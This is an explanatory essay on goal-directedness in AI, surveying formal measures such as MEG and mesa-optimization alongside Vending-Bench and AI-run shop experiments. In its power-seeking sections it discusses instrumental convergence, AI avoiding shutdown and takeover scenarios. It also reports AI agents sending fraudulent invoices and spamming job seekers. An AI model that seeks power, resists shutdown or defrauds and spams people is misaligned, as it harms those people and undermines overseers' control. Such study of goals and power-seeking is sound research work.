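# Goal-directedness in advanced AI and how AI agents could gain influence over the future

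## Goals, agents and influence: the background

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system chooses its actions because they bring about some outcome. People have a good deal of it, animals have varying amounts, and a pocket calculator has none. AI safety researchers study it because a system that pursues an outcome for months, and finds a new way to reach it when the old one fails, may end up deciding matters that its makers never meant to leave to it. What would it take for an AI system to have a goal at all? And could AI systems, with or without goals, come to determine large outcomes in the world without people making the decisions and doing the work?

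*Vending-Bench 2* is a small case that helps with both questions. In this test from Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI in charge of businesses, a language model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has to run the business for a simulated year. It finds wholesalers online, emails them, haggles, moves stock from storage to the machine and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Suppliers may overcharge or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is told at the start that its "primary goal" is to maximize its profits and bank balance, and that only the final balance counts. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of about $15,500.

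An instruction to make money is only limited evidence that GPT-6 Astra wants money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how the company gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and spammed them. Almost every agent was idle most of the time, and one, Muse, was idle for over 40 hours at a stretch. None of the agents earned anything. This is a startup's own account of three days, but it shows that agents given the same instruction can behave very differently.

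An agent's results are also ambiguous evidence of its goals. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents started 15 real businesses, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, and made no sales. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent bent on profit might behave this way if it judged that nothing was worth buying, but so might an agent that was barely trying.

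Asking the agent does not help much either. Andon Labs also runs a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an AI manager named Luna whose assigned goal is to turn a profit. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, the reason given for running a shop is that it "teaches me things pure computation can't". Language models learn from human writing, and human shopkeepers write sentences like that, so a model would produce much the same sentence whether or not anything in the system corresponded to it. A better test needs some idea of what a goal would be, which requires a few definitions.

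### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions that affect its surroundings. Many writers also include goals in the definition. In his thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) reports the common view that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He defines entity, action and perception mathematically but leaves out the pursuit of goals, which is harder to define.

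A policy is the rule that maps an agent's situation to its actions. It may involve chance, so the usual notation is π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The policy completely describes what the agent would do but doesn't explain why.

Reinforcement learning is one way to produce a policy. A training program lets the system act, scores the results with a number called the reward, and adjusts the system so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. Over many rounds, this pushes towards a policy with a high expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r₁ is the reward at the first step and T is the last step. The reward is part of the training procedure, and the vending agent does not need one while it works. It sees a bank balance, and Andon Labs uses the final balance as a score.

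A utility function is different, though people often confuse the two. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action with the largest sum of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome). Suppose one deal brings the vending agent a sure profit of $40, and another brings $100 or nothing with even odds. If utility equals dollars, the agent takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 50 compared with 40 for the safe deal. If utility is the square root of dollars, it takes the safe deal, which has an expected utility of about 6.3 compared with 5 for the gamble. An observer can write down a utility function for a system that has no such function stored inside it. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that practically any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so we can learn little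 from the formalism alone about what a powerful system would do.

The systems that now run shops are language-model agents. On its own, a large language model takes in text, writes a response and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, and the model writes a message that may contain a command, such as to send an email or search for a supplier. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the record, and the model takes its next turn. Developers have a commercial motive to build agents. Anthropic, which had a language model run a small shop, explained that the economic usefulness of such models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention.

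The loop matters for the question about wanting because much of what looks like an agent's lasting purpose depends on the record, whereas people can usually remember their plans without one. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs put under an AI manager, Mona. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said this happened because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent forgets an old order when it drops out of view.

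### What a system is for and what it wants

Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective from its own goals. A design objective is what designers, or some process of selection, shaped the system to do well. A system's own goal is something the system itself is trying to bring about. Ngo's example is insects, which help build complex hierarchical societies only because evolution gave them the right instincts, without needing any notion of the colony's success. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Ngo applies the phrase to image classifiers and says it probably also applies to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played complex video games at a very high level. Such systems can do well at their design objectives without understanding what the objectives are or how their actions serve them.

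The vending agent has at least two possible design objectives, one from its training and one from its instructions. The developer trained the model on a vast range of tasks, presumably few of which involved a vending machine. Andon Labs then gave it an instruction about profit, which the model receives as one more piece of text. If the agent has a goal of its own, that goal may match the instruction, something training favoured (finishing tasks, pleasing whoever sets them), or neither.

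A system's behavior in training does not by itself show which goal it has learned. Ngo imagines a system that is rewarded each time it solves a mathematics problem and that, during training, can think about problems but cannot seize extra resources. It could have learned to solve problems by any means possible, or to solve them by thinking. Both goals would produce the same behavior in training, and they would lead to different behavior only if the system got the chance to take over some computers.

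### Three routes to power

In this literature, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one turns out to want. Money is a mild form of it. Ngo distinguishes three ways AI systems could gain a great deal of power.

AI agents might pursue power as a means to other goals. An agent that cares about its balance in December has reason in June to keep cash in hand, find a second supplier and avoid a shutdown, though it wants none of these for their own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that some instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and self-improvement, serve almost any final goal. Ngo thinks this makes agents dangerous only if their final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from pursuing these instrumental goals, and if they follow the reasoning even when it leads to extreme results.

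AI agents might want power for its own sake. Ngo points out that evolution seems to have given people a direct drive towards power, independent of what they could use it for. Similarly, a system that earned its rewards during training by accumulating resources might come to want as many resources as possible, regardless of their use.

AI systems might also receive power without seeking it, because people give it to them. Luna is a small example. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the market's owners gave the agent $100,000 and a three-year lease. Luna did not scheme to get either. Ngo's example is a system that plays the stock market very well without understanding how its trades affect society. Accumulating wealth is the design objective its makers gave it, and it need not have any goal of its own.

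Ngo largely sets this last possibility aside, since his subject is what AI systems do on purpose. It deserves more weight, because it shows that the two questions at the start are separate. An AI system needs a goal of some kind to seek power, but it can receive power without one if somebody is willing to give it. Knowing whether an agent has goals therefore doesn't settle how much influence AI will have. A system could also gain influence in both ways, since people may put it in charge because it is useful, and it may then have reasons of its own to stay in charge.

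### People as components

On one view, powerful non-human agents are nothing new. The philosopher List (2021) argues that organized collectives such as corporations, courts and states can be goal-directed agents distinct from their members. The political scientist David Runciman, in *The Handover* (2023), calls them "artificial versions of ourselves", which people have been building for hundreds of years and have given superhuman powers. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, states and corporations can pursue purposes that outlive human beings. A company, for example, can keep the same aim for a century while all its original employees retire or die.

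Runciman, quoted in the New Statesman (2023), describes a state as "built out of human beings". A human component of a larger goal-directed system is a person whose decisions or labour the system needs in order to work, such as a payroll clerk, a customs officer or a soldier. Companies and states last so long because they can replace any one of these people, but they cannot replace all of them at once. If the whole staff stays at home, the factory stops, and if the soldiers will not fire, the general's order has no effect. So even a very powerful state has to keep enough of its people willing, or at least obedient. An AI system that could steer outcomes without human components would not have this limit, and we cannot learn from the history of companies and states how such a system would fare.

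Different components can supply decisions and labour. The agent in the vending simulation needs no human labour, because the crates are simulated, but people choose the model, write its instructions and can switch it off. The division is roughly reversed at the café in Stockholm, where Mona, with a budget of $21,000, hired staff, placed orders and secured a permit for outdoor seating, while people did the catering and took their instructions over the messaging service Slack.

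Humans still make some of the decisions in the businesses that Andon Labs runs with AI agents. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, describes its shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers". Yet the two full-time workers hired in San Francisco by Luna, an AI agent, have their contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. When one employee there arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings and then recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The agent makes the daily choices, while the company holds the money, is the legal employer and can end the experiment, which are the powers that would matter in a dispute.

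In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do exactly as it tells them. Lee grants that such a society could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He guesses that it would need tens of millions of workers and doubts they would put up with it. Elsewhere, Cotra has called it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

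Lee's doubt matters because labour is a check on rulers only if workers can withhold it together. People have often kept working for rulers they disliked, because refusing alone hurts the person who refuses and changes nothing. If the same were true under an AI ruler, people could remain indispensable and still have no say. AI would stop depending on human labour altogether only if it were self-sufficient, meaning that it had enough machinery to maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human were gone.

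### Where the positions part

The first disagreement is about what a goal is. Some see goals as a pattern in behaviour. They use a method Dennett calls the intentional stance, which treats the system as having beliefs and desires. On this view, if doing so predicts the system's behaviour well, the system has them in the sense that matters. Others look for something inside the system, such as a representation of outcomes and a process that weighs plans against one another. Ngo takes this second view and lists six traits, each of which comes in degrees. The dispute affects how one would test the vending agent for goals. Someone with the behavioural view would put it in unfamiliar situations and watch what it does, while someone with the internal view would treat good predictions as only a clue and would have to examine the model's workings.

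There are three broad positions on AI and power. The first is that capable agents will seek power. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the argument as a chain of premises, and in 2022 he put the chance of the resulting catastrophe by 2070 above 10%. The second is that advanced AI need not pursue large goals at all. Eric Drexler, for instance, describes a future in which superhuman ability is spread over many narrow services, each with a bounded task and none aiming at wider influence. The third is that people will give AI power by letting it decide more and more, because it is cheap and good at the job. Lichtenberg writes that Petersson already advises large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of the firm alongside the real one and see how near they are to "being completely replaced".

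These positions depend on different answers to questions that theory and experiment can partly answer. Carlsmith's argument depends on training and growing ability producing systems that plan towards objectives, and on those objectives making power worth seeking. Drexler's alternative is more plausible if goals appear only where developers deliberately train for them, or if the goals that do appear stay limited in scope. The behaviour of present agents is evidence about both. The view that people will hand influence over to AI requires none of these assumptions, but it needs an explanation of why people would not take the influence back. For all three positions, it also matters which abilities would be enough to gain power over people who resist, and how long AI would still need those people to mine quartz and keep power stations running.

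## Goals as a pattern in behaviour

On the behavioural view, a system has a goal if assuming it has one predicts its behaviour well. This view owes most to Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer works out what a system ought to believe and want in its situation, then expects it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts from the laws of physics and a thing's physical makeup, and the design stance, in which the observer predicts from what the parts are for. Anyone can take any of these stances towards anything, and what matters is how well each one works.

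*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating when it's cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a strong case for the intentional stance. Its policy network, the part that proposes moves, plays well even without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and lets most human opponents predict how the game will end.

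AlphaGo is a strong example in favour of the behavioural view. Its network on its own only reacts to the board, so anyone who requires inner planning has to deny that it is trying to win, and denying this doesn't help them predict how it will play. People also infer one another's goals from behaviour, and can tell that a colleague wants a promotion without examining her brain. If an AI system reliably gets around every obstacle to some outcome, the people who put the obstacles there face the same problem whatever its internal workings.

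### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. In their terms, an observer treats a system as a device by describing it with a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent by describing it with the function it optimizes. The observer starts with even odds, watches a series of actions and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

A is the average probability that the agent models assigned to the actions that occurred, and D is the same average for the device models. A model that could fit almost any behaviour has to spread its probability over many possible actions, so it does badly in this comparison.

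The test took place in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where an experimenter could move a triangle along any path. In each agent model, the triangle took the best route to one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. In each device model, a table set the next move based on the previous move and what was in front of the triangle. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The odds also favoured an agent, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that was 36 steps away, so a system can evidently be clumsy and still have a recognizable goal. Random moves fitted both kinds of model badly, but a device was more likely, with a probability of 92%.

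On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device tables explained this path much better than agents with one fixed goal did. But when the researchers allowed agents to switch goals partway, agents explained it better than the device tables by an even wider margin. Both calculations used the same moves, and only the observer's list of possible agents changed.

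### Measuring the degree

Goal-directedness comes in degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of it called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Roughly, MEG is how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

An observer who assumes a goal still has to allow for different levels of skill. For each level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible, so as not to assume anything else about the system. For a single choice, these policies have the form

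π_β(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

where U(a) is the expected utility of option a and β is the strength of the preference for better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy settles on the best option. MEG uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of options, and E is the average over the choices the system actually makes. If there are several decisions, we add their terms.

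Suppose a system has two buttons. Button A brings about an outcome with utility 1, and button B does nothing, with utility 0. The system presses A with probability 0.9. The best β is ln 9, or about 2.2, because π_β then also presses A with probability 0.9. The average log probability of the system's choices is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln ½ = −0.693 for random guessing. MEG is the difference, about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). It would be 0 if the system pressed A half the time and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it always pressed A. At 0.37 nats per press, ten presses typically give odds of about 40 to 1 for the goal over pure chance.

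A high MEG score requires choices that change when the way to reach the outcome changes, so regular behaviour alone is not enough. In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always ran left would be perfectly regular, but by the same formula its MEG with respect to the cheese would be 0, because it would reach the cheese only half the time.

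Worse-than-chance behaviour also gets a high score. A system that pressed A only 10% of the time would also have a MEG of 0.37, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because such consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as the corresponding success. They also describe a signed version, which would give this system −0.37, but use the unsigned one for simplicity. The signed version seems better for testing whether an AI agent is pursuing profit, since the unsigned one would give a high score to an agent that reliably lost money.

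MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure, MEG, in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff, a gusting wind and a goal square. MEG fell as they mixed more random moves into the policy. They then used only optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal region. MEG with respect to the official goal fell, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. But MEG stayed high when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal, because the policies always went to the nearest goal squares, as if those were the only ones.

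They also proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one. So an observer who knows which nearer outcomes to watch doesn't have to wait a year to find out whether an agent has a plan for next year.

### A goal for every behaviour

Ngo's complaint that practically any behaviour maximizes some utility function is a serious problem for all of this. Imagine a robot arm that twitches left, left, right, left, right, right and so on, in an order that depends only on its faulty wiring. Now define a utility function over complete histories:

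U(h) = 1 if h is exactly this sequence of twitches, and 0 otherwise.

Under U, every twitch is the best possible action, so the broken arm maximizes U perfectly. If the arm also reacts to touch, U can assign 1 to every history in which each twitch is the one its wiring would produce. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has used this kind of construction to argue that the class of all utility functions is far too large to capture what people mean by a goal.

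McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) present the point as a theorem in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. In their framework, an observer attributes to a system both a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. For every deterministic behaviour, some combination of the two makes that behaviour the only optimal one. The observer can always suppose the system believes that any other move would permanently ruin its chance of achieving the goal. The proof is in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which questions whether observers can in principle separate agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues tried to.

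Dennett's version of the view excludes U because it requires a goal to improve prediction as well as fit the past. U is just the sequence of the arm's twitches, so someone with that sequence and no notion of goals could predict the next twitch equally well. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework provides no way to judge which attributions are better, but they doubt that the contrived ones are ever much use in explaining a real agent.

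Making this answer precise requires restricting which goals count, for instance by penalizing long descriptions. If the arm makes 1,000 unpredictable twitches, its contrived utility function takes about 1,000 bits to write down, so describing the arm by its goal is no shorter than listing the twitches. Orseau and colleagues discuss weighting each hypothesis by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, but a general enough device can contain a planner and a goal, so the agent description can never be shorter than the device description by more than a fixed amount. Also penalizing computing time avoids this problem, but then everything may start to look like an agent, because the agent models' planning isn't counted. To correct for this, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals. This may be reasonable, but it is the observer's choice and isn't determined by the system's behaviour.

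MacDermott and colleagues restrict what a goal can be about by measuring goal-directedness towards a chosen set of variables, which can leave out the system's own actions. If the variable is the box's position on the table, and the twitching never moves the box, the arm's MEG is 0. But if the observer includes the arm's position at every moment, the contrived goal is possible again. Conversely, if the system pursues something the observer didn't think to measure, MEG will be misleadingly low.

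Another restriction is sparsity, which Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use as a stand-in for simplicity. A sparse reward function gives rewards for only a few states, or a few moves between states. "Reach the charging station" needs a single reward, whereas the twitching arm would need one for every twitch. Xu and Rivera ask how much likelier a policy π is to arise from optimizing random sparse rewards than from a random draw over all policies:

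G(π) = P(π | sparse rewards) / P(π | random draw)

A policy that is near-optimal for many sparse goals has a high G. Since the ratio is hard to compute directly, a trained classifier estimates where a policy came from. If it gives a probability of 0.8 to sparse rewards, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The test used 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. The best indicator of goal-directedness was how often a policy's actions led straight back to the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed took fewer of these actions and tended to reach more of the other states. This makes sense, since pursuing most goals requires moving to a different state.

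Xu and Rivera's test on language models is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B models on mathematics problems, some with a training signal from every token (a word or part of one) in each text and others with a signal from only one random token. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their internal activations, and it still worked on models trained on different problems. But it detected which training signal a model had received, and only an analogy connects a sparse training signal with having a goal.

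Sparsity is also an imperfect test of which goals are natural. A nurse who wants to keep a patient comfortable all night has an ordinary goal, but it is at stake every minute and so isn't sparse. The contrived U above is as sparse as possible, because it rewards only one history. Attaching rewards to states or moves, rather than whole histories, is what rules it out. The triviality objection therefore refutes the idea that a system has a goal whenever its behaviour fits some utility function. It doesn't refute the behavioural view, but it does mean that anyone who holds that view must say which goals they will consider, and why.

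### Predicting what happens in new situations

The predictions that matter for safety are about situations in which nobody has yet observed the system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how far past behaviour can support such predictions. They mostly made assumptions that help the observer, namely that the system maximizes expected utility, that the observer can see that utility, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where it trained. The observer doesn't know the system's world model, meaning its picture of what causes what.

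Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In training, treatment 1 leads to a good outcome for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Doctors want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit all the training data. In one, treatment 1 would help 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 would help 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%. So two systems with the same goal and the same record in training would choose opposite treatments for these patients.

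Bellot and colleagues also show when an observer can rule out a decision. In the medical case, the smallest possible advantage that the system could see in treatment 1 over treatment 0 is

P₁(level, good) + P₀(level, bad) − 1

where P₁(level, good) is the share of training patients on treatment 1 who had the new blood pressure level and a good outcome, and P₀(level, bad) is the share on treatment 0 who had that level and a bad outcome. The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the total is above zero. Here it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and the corresponding figure for ruling out treatment 1 is −0.8, so either choice remains possible. The total can be positive only if the new condition was already common in training.

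Observing a system in several different settings narrows the possibilities. But if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules nothing out. No amount of behaviour can show whether the system considers its own decisions fair, meaning that the result it expects would have been the same if a patient's sex or race had been different.

The observer may also be uncertain about the goal itself. The medical AI, for example, may have learned to pursue its own notion of health, which only correlates with the measure its developers used. If the observer can assume nothing about the correlation, they can't predict how the AI will behave in new settings. If the AI's notion also indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does, the observer can again set some limits, but in the example they are wider than before (−0.64 and −0.82).

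Someone who holds the behavioural view can reply that a goal is a pattern in everything a system *would* do, including in situations that haven't come up. The two medical systems then do differ in their behaviour, but the observer hasn't seen the difference yet. This is a fair defence of the view as an account of what goals are. The view is much less reassuring as a method for finding out an AI system's goals before deployment, because the observer hasn't yet seen the behaviour that matters.

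### Reading wants into language models

Language models' goals are also hard to infer from their behaviour, because much of that behaviour is text and the models learned from text by people who had goals. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the idea that these models are cultural technologies like photocopiers or printing presses. They argue that even a model's novel text may inherit its meaning from the human originals, although they think the idea faces a separate challenge in explaining how a model's text can refer to new things. If they are right about inheritance, Luna's remark about running a shop could be meaningful even if Luna wants nothing.

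In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein split the question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions into two parts, one about internal representations and one about dispositions to act. On the behavioural view, the dispositions matter more, and what an agent buys is better evidence of its goals than what it says. The mathematics of maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) supports this preference. Every deterministic policy can have the maximum MEG score with respect to its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that researchers would learn very little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

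A better target for the vending agent would be its year-end bank balance. MEG requires researchers to run many policies in the same environment, which they could in principle do with a simulated vending machine but not with a real shop in San Francisco. Even in simulation, a low score could mean that the agent lacks skill, not that it isn't pursuing the target. Tom Everitt and others have proposed first measuring what a system can do, then how fully it uses that ability.

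### Is there a fact of the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system and should not be treated as a property of the system alone. Several of their examples vary the case of the mouse and the cheese. If the grid contains no cheese, searching for it and wandering about are equally successful, so the results cannot distinguish them. If a stone replaces the mouse, its best possible behaviour is the same as its random behaviour, because it cannot move. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, even a random walk counts as perfect pursuit of the black hole.

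Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that MEG is 0 for the mouse without cheese, and may also be 0 for the stone. They object that 0 is the highest score any behaviour could get in a grid without cheese, so MEG can't distinguish a starving mouse from an indifferent one there. This would be a serious flaw in a measure of how strong a desire is, but MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, and they say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter can also distinguish the two mice by adding cheese to the grid and seeing which one runs to it.

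Their argument from granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or merely to claim it. All of these goals fit the run, and an observer can always add another condition that still fits. Goals are even harder to identify when agents interact. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Known methods for solving such problems need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents.

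They still accept these measures as useful heuristics, provided that researchers are open about their assumptions. This is a large concession, since usefulness was always the test on Dennett's view. A score that depends on the observer's assumptions is also not arbitrary if some assumptions predict better than others. In the balloon experiment, the observer chose whether to assume that agents can switch goals, but any observer could check that this assumption made the observed path enormously more probable. Similarly, an experimenter can find out whether the mouse wanted cheese in particular by swapping the cheese for another food.

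This answer works only where somebody can run the test. Two attributions may give the same predictions for everything a developer can safely try, but different predictions for what the system would do with access to a bank or a power grid, just as the two medical systems' outputs matched for every patient in training. Past predictive success is then no reason to prefer one attribution over the other. MacDermott and colleagues recognize this weakness in their own measure, and suggest that if researchers could reverse-engineer the algorithm a neural network has learned, they might be able to identify goals that still hold when the situation changes.

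## Goals as something inside the system

Two programs could each steer a robot through the same 100 mazes in different ways. One is a lookup table that holds a move for every square of every maze. The other is a planner that finds the exit on a map, works out where different sequences of moves would lead, and chooses the shortest one that ends at the exit. If the table holds the same moves that the planner would choose, the two robots take identical steps in all 100 mazes, and any measure based on those runs gives them the same score. But if someone then moves the exit of one maze from the top right corner to the bottom left, the planner's robot goes to the new exit while the table's robot still goes to the top right.

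A programmer who had read both programs could have predicted this without running either, which is the best reason to think that having a goal is a fact about how a system works. The planner stores the exit's location as a separate item that the rest of the program uses, so changing that item redirects the robot. The table has no such item, only moves chosen by someone who had the exit in mind.

Moving the exit is a behavioural test that the table fails, but a bigger table could also store moves for the new exit. No table could store moves for every layout, though, because a 10-by-10 grid where any square may be a wall has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible layouts. A robot that does well on random layouts must therefore be computing its moves somehow, and to that extent behaviour is evidence about mechanism. But the mechanism also determines what the robot does in situations that nobody tests.

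Psychologists use much the same test on rats. In the version described in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), an experimenter moves the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, this is evidence of a goal, but if it keeps going there, the behaviour looks like a habit. Abel and Ho think goals characteristically combine with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Goals also combine with one another in a way that behaviours do not. Suppose a rat knows one route that collects a big cheese and a small one on the left, and another that collects the big cheese and a small one on the right. If it averaged the routes, it might go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a route.

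### A search and an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known internal definition. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. The maze planner is an optimizer under this definition, but the lookup table is not. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer either, because its designer did the searching rather than the cap itself.

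Training is also a search, through possible settings of a neural network. If it finds a network that runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is just one that led to good results in training. Suppose a network earns a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. If it learned to reach red things, then in a maze with blue doors and some red furniture it would navigate skilfully to the furniture. The inner alignment problem is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the training objective.

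Under this definition, an objective counts as a mesa-objective only if the system uses it to choose what to do. This is a good answer to the complaint that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, as Hubinger and colleagues grant, but it doesn't use that objective to choose anything.

Why would training produce a search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let P be the total selection that training can do, in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and that finding a network able to do x bits of selection for itself costs f(x) bits. The selection available for each situation is then

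(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training can apply 1,000 bits of selection (P), divided evenly among the kinds of situation the network faces. Using 300 of them produces a network that runs its own search, which adds 20 bits in each situation. With 10 kinds of situation, training does better without the search, because each kind gets 100 bits (1,000/10) rather than 90 (700/10 + 20). With 100 kinds, it does better with the search, because each gets 27 bits rather than 10. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications, but it illustrates why varied tasks should favour networks that plan.

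The definition also has weaknesses. Richard Ngo points out that it doesn't distinguish planners from local optimizers such as gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly makes small adjustments that improve the score. Requiring search also seems too strict, since it implies that AlphaGo's policy network, which plays without searching, has no goal of winning. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

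### Would the system act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement of a search and defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Setting off to the right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and setting off to the left with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after the cheese and has had enough tries to learn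 about the ice will then set off to the left.

A thermostat fails this test. If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy doesn't change after training.

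Language-model agents are harder to classify. While the vending agent works, its network is as fixed as the thermostat's wiring, but its record keeps growing. If the agent noticed in its sales figures that customers had begun to buy more at higher prices, and raised its prices, it would pass the test without retraining.

The same method can distinguish ends from means. The experimenter cuts the link between a possible means and its further effects, then checks whether the system still adapts when the ways it can affect the means change. If the vending agent wants sales only for the money, it should stop adjusting its prices to sell more once it knows that sales no longer add to its balance. The answer depends on what the experimenter measures, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the model leaves out the bank balance, sales will look like the final goal.

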